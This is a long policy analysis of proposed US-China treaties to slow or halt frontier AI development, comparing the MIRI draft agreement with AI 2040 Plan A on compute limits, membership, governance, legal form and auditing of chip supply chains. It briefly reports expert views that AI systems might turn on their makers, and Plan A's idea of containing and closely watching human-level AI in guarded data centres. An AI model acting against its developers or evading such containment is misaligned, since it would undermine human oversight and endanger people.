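# A verified US-China treaty on AI development: members, audit rights and the checking of chip purchases

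## What the treaty would do, and what the United States and China have agreed so far

A treaty on AI development would commit states to common limits on how they build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) and let them check one another's compliance. No such treaty exists. Two groups of researchers have published detailed proposals, both of which begin with a deal between the United States and China, where companies do most of the work at the frontier of AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes that the two countries slow AI development together. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all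 cognitive tasks. Both groups campaign for what they propose, so their estimates of what is feasible come from advocates.

### Why treaty designers look to chips

Developers build an AI model by training it. A program works through huge amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters until the model performs well. These parameters, also called weights, number in the hundreds of billions or more, and anyone with a copy of them has the whole model. Running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference.

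Training and inference both take AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100 that do very many simple calculations at once. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and analysts usually measure a training run by the total FLOP it uses. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), and in training it achieves perhaps half of that. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would take a single H100 about 63 years, or a thousand of them a little over three weeks.

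That arithmetic is much of the case for building a treaty on chips. A developer who wants a powerful model within months needs thousands of chips, which are expensive, specialised and made in very few places, whereas a person can carry an algorithm across a border in their memory. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not a listed co-author, points out that only a few companies design AI chips (Nvidia in the United States, Huawei in China) and only a few can manufacture them (TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States, SMIC in China). Most of the finished chips go into data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report his team's estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits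 in large data centres that a state could declare.

Treaty designers want to limit the capability of AI systems, but nobody can count capability directly, so they use chips as a stand-in. This measure becomes less accurate over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Much of the difference between the two designs is in how they deal with this problem.

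A treaty also needs verification and enforcement. If a state promises not to train models above a certain size, verification is how other states find out whether it keeps that promise, through records, inspections, devices attached to the chips, or spying. Enforcement is what they do if it does not. Good verification does not guarantee compliance, because a state can still expel the inspectors and openly start a forbidden training run. MIRI's researchers make the same distinction, and rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, direct disruption against states that openly break the rules.

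### Two full designs

| | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades | Superintelligence in about 2040 instead of about 2030 |
| Limit on training | No runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP | A ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together |
| Research on algorithms | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Nearly all of it public, with joint bans on the most dangerous directions |
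| New models at the frontier | None | Yes, but with secret weights |
| Use of existing AI | Continues | Continues |

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the treaty's authorities would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

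The upper limit is low enough to prohibit training runs for models that were already short of the frontier in 2025. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese company DeepSeek needed about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI needed about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. The treaty would bar both companies from repeating those runs. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows at what size a training run becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could do enormous harm, while setting it too low would only mean giving up some useful technology. They leave the exact figures open to negotiation.

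The draft also requires monitoring of groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Someone with an unmonitored group of 16 H100s, running at half their rated speed, could evade the approval rule fairly easily, since training would reach the rule's 10²² FLOP threshold in about two weeks. Reaching the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for the outright prohibition would take about four years.

The more controversial part of the draft is a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Without it, a limit on training size would become less effective, gradually or suddenly, as developers found ways to use less computation. Scher and colleagues put the historical rate of improvement in algorithms at about a factor of three a year, meaning that each year developers need only a third as many operations to reach the same level of capability. If that continued,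 a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. An approach other than today's deep learning might need far less computing power from the start. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary consumer computers to enforce the limit. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it workable here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work.

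Under the treaty, people could still use existing models, and developers could train small ones freely and medium-sized ones with methods from an approved list. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be explicitly exempt. The treaty would not require AI chips to be destroyed. The proposal acknowledges that keeping them shortens breakout time, which is how long a state that leaves or breaks the treaty needs to gain a dangerous lead. Such a state could move quickly with the chips still in place, but might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. The halt would last until, among other things, researchers had a record of several years of solving problems of alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

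Plan A is a year-by-year story with technical supplements. It assumes that the American government makes good decisions, while every other government acts as the AI Futures Project thinks it really would. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. At the launch, Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the group's view as a belief that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

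In the story, the United States and China publicly declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models for about six months in 2029. After long negotiations, training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability. The same companies as before build the models, in data centres that both governments monitor, and the two countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts. They then put very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment, and allow superintelligence only around 2040. In the story, it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Even with this slowdown, Rodriguez and Cox note, the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

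Plan A does not set its ceiling in FLOP. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the supplements, leaves the two countries to agree which capabilities are too dangerous and when, and which algorithms to allow. This is more flexible than MIRI's number but much vaguer. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on a passage in the scenario in which a training practice is banned once a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. It argues that Plan A would make AI research visible but has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit, leaving strong countries to pressure weak ones as usual. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which answers a different critic, stresses that all the evidence behind a ban would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. That would help outsiders catch a bad decision, but it does not settle what happens if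 the United States and China disagree about the same evidence.

The plan's most unusual feature is public access to AI research, which it calls total research transparency. The plan would provide this by splitting AI work between two kinds of site. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers, whose conversations could stay private. All training and experimentation would take place in research data centres, where the companies' code, algorithms, experiments and training records would be open to the public on request. Outsiders could even buy computing time there and run their own experiments on unfinished models. The model weights would stay secret. To protect them, the plan would limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second and make public a copy of everything sent out. Alexander writes that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades.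 That is true of a model of several hundred terabytes, but a two-terabyte model, with roughly a trillion parameters at two bytes each, could be copied out in 23 days, so for models of that size the public copy matters more than the cap.

The treaty would make algorithms public, partly to reduce the incentive to race. According to the proposal, AI companies race because a better algorithm gives them an advantage over competitors, and that motive largely disappears if every competitor sees the algorithm at once. Openness would also let academics and rival companies examine safety claims that only a developer's own staff can judge today. The drawback is that secret projects can read the same publications. The supplement gives a very rough guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary and 14%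 if they could not leave it. The proposal accepts this leakage because it treats poor regulation as a greater concern than secret projects. It also aims for most progress to come from larger training runs and as little as possible from new algorithms, so that there is less to leak.

The two designs therefore handle knowledge in opposite ways. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the field advanced through open publication, since Google published the transformer and other companies built on it, and that a treaty ought to punish the spread of such ideas. Someone on the project's side replied that limits on what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both points seem right. Which matters more depends on whether an efficient new algorithm could make large data centres unnecessary, because publishing it under Plan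 A would then show others how to evade the treaty.

Plan A would, however, end the release of new open-weight models at the frontier, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the reasons. A secret project could use such a model to speed up its own research, and in the scenario's default trajectory only two months separate AI at the level of top experts from superintelligence. Users can also strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, raising the fear that it would help terrorists design biological weapons.

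### What each design assumes about the danger

Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, and that failure would plausibly mean human extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything, and they argue that no government would tolerate a risk of that size in any other field. The survey is weak evidence for the true level of risk, but their argument requires little more than that people who know the technology have not ruled the risk out, and the survey is better evidence for that.

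Plan A is hardly more optimistic. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Rodriguez that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and he and his co-authors put the chance that they adopt it or something like it at 5–20%. Plan A differs from MIRI on AI at about the human level. It argues that people could keep such systems inside guarded data centres, watch them closely and get useful alignment research out of them even if they were not fully trustworthy. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers to solve alignment alone. Scher and colleagues consider this approach an irresponsible gamble, because systems weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones bring the danger that the research is supposed to remove.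 They want to stop before anyone has trained a system that can automate AI research, because after that a treaty would have to control inference as well as training.

The two groups also disagree about how long a treaty could last. The AI Futures Project takes a full halt, which it calls "Plan S", seriously, but expects that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and restart the race under worse conditions. Alexander cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for some three decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. He adds that a state might hide a small share of its chips, estimated at 1.5%, and that a secret project using them could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. The precedents do not clearly favour either side,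 because a treaty as durable as START would outlast Plan A's timetable and give MIRI's halt a generation, while one as brief as the Iran agreement would be too short for either plan. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might fail, but they would rather prepare for a long halt and shorten it later than discover that ten years was too little.

### Declarations without limits

Both groups treat a much weaker version of the treaty as a beginning. Each state would tell the others how many AI chips it has, where they are and who owns them, and would give notice of large training runs, but it would accept no limit on its chips or training runs. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, as arms control has often done. In Plan A, the first step is to publicly declare computing infrastructure.

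Such a treaty could be worth having even though it would not slow AI development, because a later limit would need a starting inventory of chips, which gets harder to compile every year as chips spread. It would also show whether the two governments can exchange sensitive figures at all, with only modest political difficulty.

A declaration is only a promise, and Scher and colleagues expect that each country would assume the other was hiding chips. To rely on the declared figures, each side would have to confirm that the other's declared sites do what their owners report and that no undeclared sites exist. The second task is harder because it means ruling out hidden sites across a whole country. Without it, the treaty would verify only the sites each government chose to declare.

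### What the two governments have agreed

So far the two governments have agreed only to communicate about AI. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026, and on 25 September the White House published a list of outcomes. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported two that concern AI. The first is a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. (President Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the dialogue's name does not refer to superintelligence in MIRI's sense.) The second is a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents, which some have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what each side would have to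 tell the other.

American officials were quick to say that the dialogue should have limits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI, according to the same report.

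In the second week of November, before the leaders' next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations slightly by saying that the two sides would work out ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced AI systems, according to VOA (2026), citing Reuters. Shared tests would be a real technical step, since any limit on capability depends on an agreed way to measure it. But the emergency mechanism that Bessent had discussed with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September was not yet working, and officials still relied on contacting one another directly. At the end of that week, the United States and nine partners, not including China, signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains, pledging to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposes closed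 and exclusive groupings in AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA pointed out that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, so outsiders know of it only from officials' descriptions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The understanding concerns how the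 two militaries use AI and does not limit how capable future models may be.

Trump's remarks after the meeting were mixed. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times, that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of trillions of dollars in value. VOA quotes him as opposed to "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said that the agreement on military AI did not affect the competition between the two countries. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent. US policy is still to keep the best chips from China, but a treaty of this kind would need the two countries to count them together.

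As of late November 2026, nothing the two governments have announced limits AI development or gives inspectors from one country the right to enter a data centre in the other. An exchange of chip declarations alone would go further than anything they have agreed.

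## Which countries would have to join, and who would run the treaty

A treaty on AI development could begin with the United States and China alone, but it would soon lose its effect if no other country joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That developer would need chips, and no country makes advanced AI chips without equipment or parts from abroad. The most important members are therefore the countries that could supply chips to outsiders and those that host many chips.

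### The chip supply chain

The chain starts with chip design, where Nvidia holds an estimated 88% of the world market for graphics processing units (GPUs) used in AI, according to *The Compute Hierarchy*, an analysis by TRENDS, a think tank in Abu Dhabi. GPUs are the most common AI chips, but Google and Amazon design other kinds for their own data centres, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips is smaller. This hardly matters for the treaty. Google and Amazon are American too, and the largest designers elsewhere, such as Huawei, are Chinese, so no third country could block an agreement at the design stage.

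Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Manufacturers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. If the Netherlands stayed out of the treaty, the damage would come slowly, because a buyer would still need years to build a factory around the machines and learn to run it. But over a treaty lasting decades, a state that wanted a chip industry beyond the inspectors' reach would start by going to ASML. Japan is in much the same position, because its companies supply other equipment and chemicals that factories cannot easily replace.

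Taiwan could do harm much faster, because TSMC could ship finished processors to a customer outside the treaty within months. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to TRENDS. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced factories but do far less business. SMIC makes Huawei's chips in China, using older lithography machines because ASML does not sell EUV machines there.

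AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor. Until recently, only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States could make it in quantity. South Korea could therefore block the treaty as well. It is also closer than any other third country to having the whole supply chain within its borders, because Samsung makes both processors and memory and already owns EUV machines.

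China is trying to build a complete chip supply chain of its own. Agent Phenomenology's *Observatory*, a website of unclear authorship, cites Tom's Hardware for the claim that Huawei's Atlas 350 card has 112 gigabytes of memory supplied by Huawei itself. One product is little evidence of how much of this memory Huawei can make. Equipment is still a weakness. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite restrictions on sales to it. As China needs fewer foreign suppliers, pressure from the Netherlands or South Korea will reveal and limit less of its output, and the treaty will depend more on monitoring inside Chinese factories.

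Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, expects the other suppliers' cooperation to be easy to get. He writes that all the relevant companies are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The history of American export controls suggests it would be harder. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of those controls, says that the October 2022 rules drew Japan and the Netherlands into the rivalry with China against their will, and that both still push back on parts of the rules. Both mostly went along, however, and a treaty that China had also signed would be easier for them to accept, because they would not have to take sides against a large customer.

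Countries that host data centres have a different kind of influence. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. That leaves about 10% outside the two main parties, nearly seven times the 1.5% of chips that Plan A warns a state might hide. For now this capacity is scattered. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. They knew of no major operational concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. But Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* forecasts that by 2030 companies from outside the United States and China will manage about 20% of AI computing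 power, twice their present share.

The Gulf states are the hosts to watch because they have the energy and money for very large sites. *The UAE Deal That Could Reshape the AI Race* (The Bismarck Cables newsletter, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department moved the United Arab Emirates into the export category for America's closest allies in July 2026. The Emirati government and G42, the national AI company, can now buy AI chips and servers without a licence. These purchases strengthen the Emirates' bargaining position, because a country with a large stock of chips loses less if a treaty later cuts off its supply.

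### Taiwan

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would not sign a treaty that listed it as a member state. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. Yet the treaty's rules would have to cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan from the start, and only the Taiwanese government can enforce rules there. That government already runs export controls and in 2025 added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers.

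The difficulty appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. The draft's preamble refers to "the States concluding this Treaty", and its first article allows only parties to operate AI chips or AI chip factories that could be dangerous without supervision. Read literally, those provisions would keep Taiwan out and forbid TSMC from making AI chips. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law, and existing agreements offer several ways around the problem.

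- **Customs territory.** The World Trade Organization admits any customs territory that runs its own external trade, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan joined in January 2002, a few weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", and has the rights of a full member.
- **Fishing entity.** The convention that manages tuna stocks in the western and central Pacific lets a "fishing entity" accept its rules through a separate written instrument. Taiwan takes part in the commission's decisions on this basis, under the name Chinese Taipei, and China is a member too.
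- **Inspection without membership.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ceased to treat Taiwan as a member after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971. Its inspectors have nevertheless continued to visit Taiwan's nuclear sites, under an agreement that the agency, the United States and Taiwan signed that year.

The nuclear arrangement is the closest precedent because it concerns inspections of sensitive technology, and Beijing has tolerated it for over half a century. But it gives Taiwan duties without a vote, and Taiwan's government would have good reason to ask for one, since the treaty could not work without Taiwan's factories. Taiwan could have both duties and a vote if it joined as a "chip-producing entity", modelled on the fishing formula. Beijing does not always tolerate Taiwan's participation, though. Since 2017 it has kept Taiwan out of the World Health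 Organization's annual assembly, even as an observer.

Any version of the treaty would need inspectors in the chip factories. Alexander describes a system in which the United States and China both help audit chip production. Taiwan is unlikely to let Chinese officials into TSMC's plants, which hold some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world. It could more easily admit inspectors from an international agency or from countries that both sides accept. The United States could also vouch for TSMC's output itself, since it already claims jurisdiction over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, but China would then have to rely on its rival to report where most of the world's advanced chips had gone.

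### What other countries would be offered

Plan A offers other countries material benefits but little say. Alexander expects them to join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, and so in effect a share of the world's computing power, as well as access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these create. He thinks their membership is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, however, says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the deal cannot stay bilateral, since other countries will also build AI and large parts of the supply chain lie outside the United States and China. The two governments would consult others from the start, and within a year or two most major countries would belong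 to a group called the Consortium in the scenario. Kokotajlo seems right, at least about Taiwan and South Korea, given the chip factories there.

To make the deal reversible, Kokotajlo's team suggests that the United States could build new data centres in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's chips without bloodshed if the agreement collapsed. The host countries would gain investment and computing power, but the sites would be there partly so that a foreign government could destroy them.

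Plan A's openness about research may matter more to these countries. A company in France or India could use the same algorithms as the leading American developers and have a chance to catch up. The MIRI draft cannot offer that because it bans the training of new frontier models. Scher and colleagues propose security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if those benefits are not enough. They also expect other governments to want to join once those governments understand the danger, but this is the least certain part of their argument.

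Some of these countries could try to build frontier AI themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that middle powers could produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their chips and bringing leading researchers home. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But it concedes that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. The MIRI draft would prohibit such a project, while Plan A would permit it under the common ceiling. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and market size to keep real choices open. Countries with that bargaining strength may want more than observer status.

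A government that refused to join the MIRI agreement would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The treaty text on the book's website would go further and require parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop dangerous development in non-member states. Its drafters cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The drafters think a single holdout that built superintelligence would be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so they want a stricter standard than the nuclear treaty has achieved.

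The United States has tried making access to chips conditional. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* analyses the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 rule that put most countries in a middle tier, with caps on the advanced chips they could buy and strict checks on the buyers. The rule would also have required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The US government withdrew it in May 2025. A treaty could use similar tiers and let countries reach the top one by joining, but this would not attract a country that already gets its chips on the best terms, as the United Arab Emirates now does.

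### Pax Silica

America's partners already have an organisation for the AI supply chain, but it was not built for a deal with China. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. It said the initiative would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could pressure other countries, and denied that the aim was to isolate anyone. All the countries that signed the supply-chain declaration of November 2026, called the San Francisco Declaration, take part in Pax Silica. VOA lists them as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel, the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Besides their pledge against theft and smuggling, the signatories called for coordinated action against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", and promised to protect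 the ports, energy systems and networks the supply chain relies on.

China's foreign ministry also described its objection as opposition to dividing countries along ideological lines. The objection is easy to understand, since China is the obvious target of measures against smuggled chips. Under a treaty, the same governments would share records of chip production and sales with Beijing, which is nearly the opposite of what they have just agreed to do.

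Countries that cooperate against smuggling have to trace chips from the factory to the buyer, and a chip register needs the same information, so some of the work would carry over. But neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed the November declaration, so Pax Silica is not a ready-made list of treaty members.

### Who would run it

The simplest arrangement is for the United States and China to check each other's sites with their own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did with nuclear missiles. Inspections could also cover sites in other countries. In 1987, five European countries that hosted American missiles agreed to admit Soviet inspectors under a treaty to which they were not parties. The MIRI draft starts from this two-power model, with the United States and China as the first members of an Executive Council. Each would make its own efforts to verify compliance,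 while a technical body coordinated the limits and the checks. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, though they expect it to add states with particular power over AI development.

The treaty text on the book's website instead proposes a new International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. Every party would have one vote in a general conference. An Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, would decide most questions by majority. In an emergency, the agency's director-general could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Ten of the council's 15 members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to confirm the change.

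Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept that. Either could lose a vote on how its largest companies may operate. Britain, France and Russia would also have permanent seats, while the Netherlands and South Korea would not. The draft also allows little time. Parties would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to move their larger groups of chips into declared facilities, under monitoring by an agency that does not yet exist. The chemical weapons inspectorate had about four years to prepare, from the signing of its convention in 1993 to the start of its work in 1997. An agency would still be useful where American or Chinese inspectors would be unwelcome, especially in Taiwan.

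In Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results. This fits current attitudes in Washington better than an agency would, since American officials have ruled out anything that resembles global governance. Kokotajlo compares the daily work to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact while their governments kept spying on each other. The countries would still have to make some decisions jointly. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out, companies would have to publish new algorithms, and the Consortium would then decide which were too dangerous to use.

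Plan A does not specify how decisions would be made. Kokotajlo admits that he and his co-authors "handwave" over how much power each country would have. In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators think it is fine, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a joint ban. The critical essay *AI 2040* argues that Plan A has this gap because any voting rule that suited one country would tend not to suit the other, and neither would give third countries the deciding vote. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better structure, and that transparency with improvised bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

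A rule for deadlocks would help more than a voting rule. If the two countries cannot agree to raise Plan A's ceiling on capability, the ceiling stays where it is, so disagreement favours caution. Disagreement over a new technique has the opposite effect, because a company may use the technique until both governments agree to ban it. The treaty could instead suspend any disputed technique for a fixed period while the two sides examined the evidence. Either country might abuse this rule to hold the other back, but the time limit would reduce the damage, and neither could be outvoted.

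### The legal form

In international law, any binding written agreement between states is a treaty, whatever its title. American law uses the word more narrowly, and a president has several ways to make a commitment.

| Form | Approval needed in the United States | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | New START, 2010 (71 votes to 26) |
| Executive agreement with Congress | Majorities in both houses | SALT I interim agreement on missiles, 1972 |
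| Executive agreement by the president alone | None | US-Soviet hotline, 1963 |
| Political commitment, not legally binding | None | Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 |

A two-thirds vote in the Senate is very hard to win. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. Even a ratified treaty might not last, because presidents have withdrawn from ratified arms control treaties without asking the Senate, most recently in 2019 and 2020. Ratification would be much easier in China, because the Communist Party controls the legislature.

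A political commitment is the quickest form and would be enough for an exchange of chip declarations. It is also the easiest to abandon, as the United States did with the Iran agreement in 2018, and it could not by itself oblige an American company to open its data centre to Chinese inspectors. Even after the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress had to pass a law in 1998 setting out how foreign inspectors could enter private plants and when they would need a warrant. A separate statute forbids the executive to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress, and lawyers could argue over whether that statute covers AI chips.

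Congress would therefore probably have to vote before regular inspections could begin, whichever form of agreement the president chose. With an executive agreement, majorities in both houses could approve the commitment and create the inspection powers in the same law, without needing the votes of 67 senators.

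## Declaring chip purchases and checking the declarations

A treaty that relies on counting chips needs a register of the parties' AI chips that lists each chip's owner, type and location. Under the MIRI draft, each party would submit its first register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues ask for the location, type and number of chips, any serial numbers, and the equipment that connects them, since connected chips can train a large model together. A party would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before anyone moved chips, even within one country, and inspectors could watch the move.

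Plan A would collect much the same information by registering companies. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, explains that chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would all register with the government and admit inspectors. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Alexander compares this to American rules on addictive medicines, which track a drug from the factory to the pharmacy, and guesses that the requirements would raise chip prices by a few percent. The paperwork is comparable, but chip records would have to satisfy much more suspicious readers than pharmacy records do, because a rival power would rely on them for its security.

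Companies and governments would fill in the register themselves. Inspectors could rely on it only if a false entry would conflict with records that somebody else keeps.

### One batch, from factory to data centre

Suppose Nvidia orders 10,000 H100s. TSMC prints the processors on silicon wafers, about 60 to a wafer, and some come out faulty. If 70% of them work, TSMC needs about 238 wafers. TSMC would report how many wafers it processed, how many processors passed testing and how many it scrapped. Inspectors could then compare the number of wafers with Nvidia's orders and payments.

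The weak point is the yield, the share of processors that work. Factories keep it secret because it largely determines their costs. If a manager reported a yield of 55%, about 2,100 good processors from this batch would go unrecorded, even though the wafer count would still be correct. Inspectors would therefore need to see the test results and watch the factory destroy its rejects.

Memory deliveries offer another check. Each H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the batch needs 50,000. The memory maker would report how many stacks it sent to the packaging plant, where machines mount the processor and its memory on a common base. Anyone who hid those 2,100 processors would also have to explain about 10,700 surplus stacks, or get help from a memory company that may be in another country. Some stacks break during packaging, so the number delivered would never exactly match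 the number in declared chips, but losing more than a fifth of the stacks would look suspicious.

After packaging, each chip can carry its own serial number, so inspectors can track it individually. A server maker such as Foxconn or Supermicro installs the chips, usually eight to a server, and would report which serial numbers went into which of the 1,250 servers. Its invoices should match Nvidia's sales and the buyer's accounts, which auditors and tax authorities also see. If the servers cross a border, customs officers on both sides record them, and a shipment declared as AI servers when it leaves Taiwan should be declared as AI servers where it arrives.

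The buyer would then report the purchase and the site, and the data centre's operator would confirm the delivery. The operator's power contract provides a rough check. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the batch needs nearly 13 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site with a five-megawatt supply cannot be running all of it. Smaller discrepancies are much harder to detect. If the operator secretly moved a tenth of the servers elsewhere, demand would fall by little more than a megawatt, and a week of lighter use could reduce it by the same amount.

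All these records can agree without showing who the real buyer is. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a part made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching part. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Analysts later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of these parts. TSMC's count of wafers may have been accurate even though the parts ended up with Huawei.

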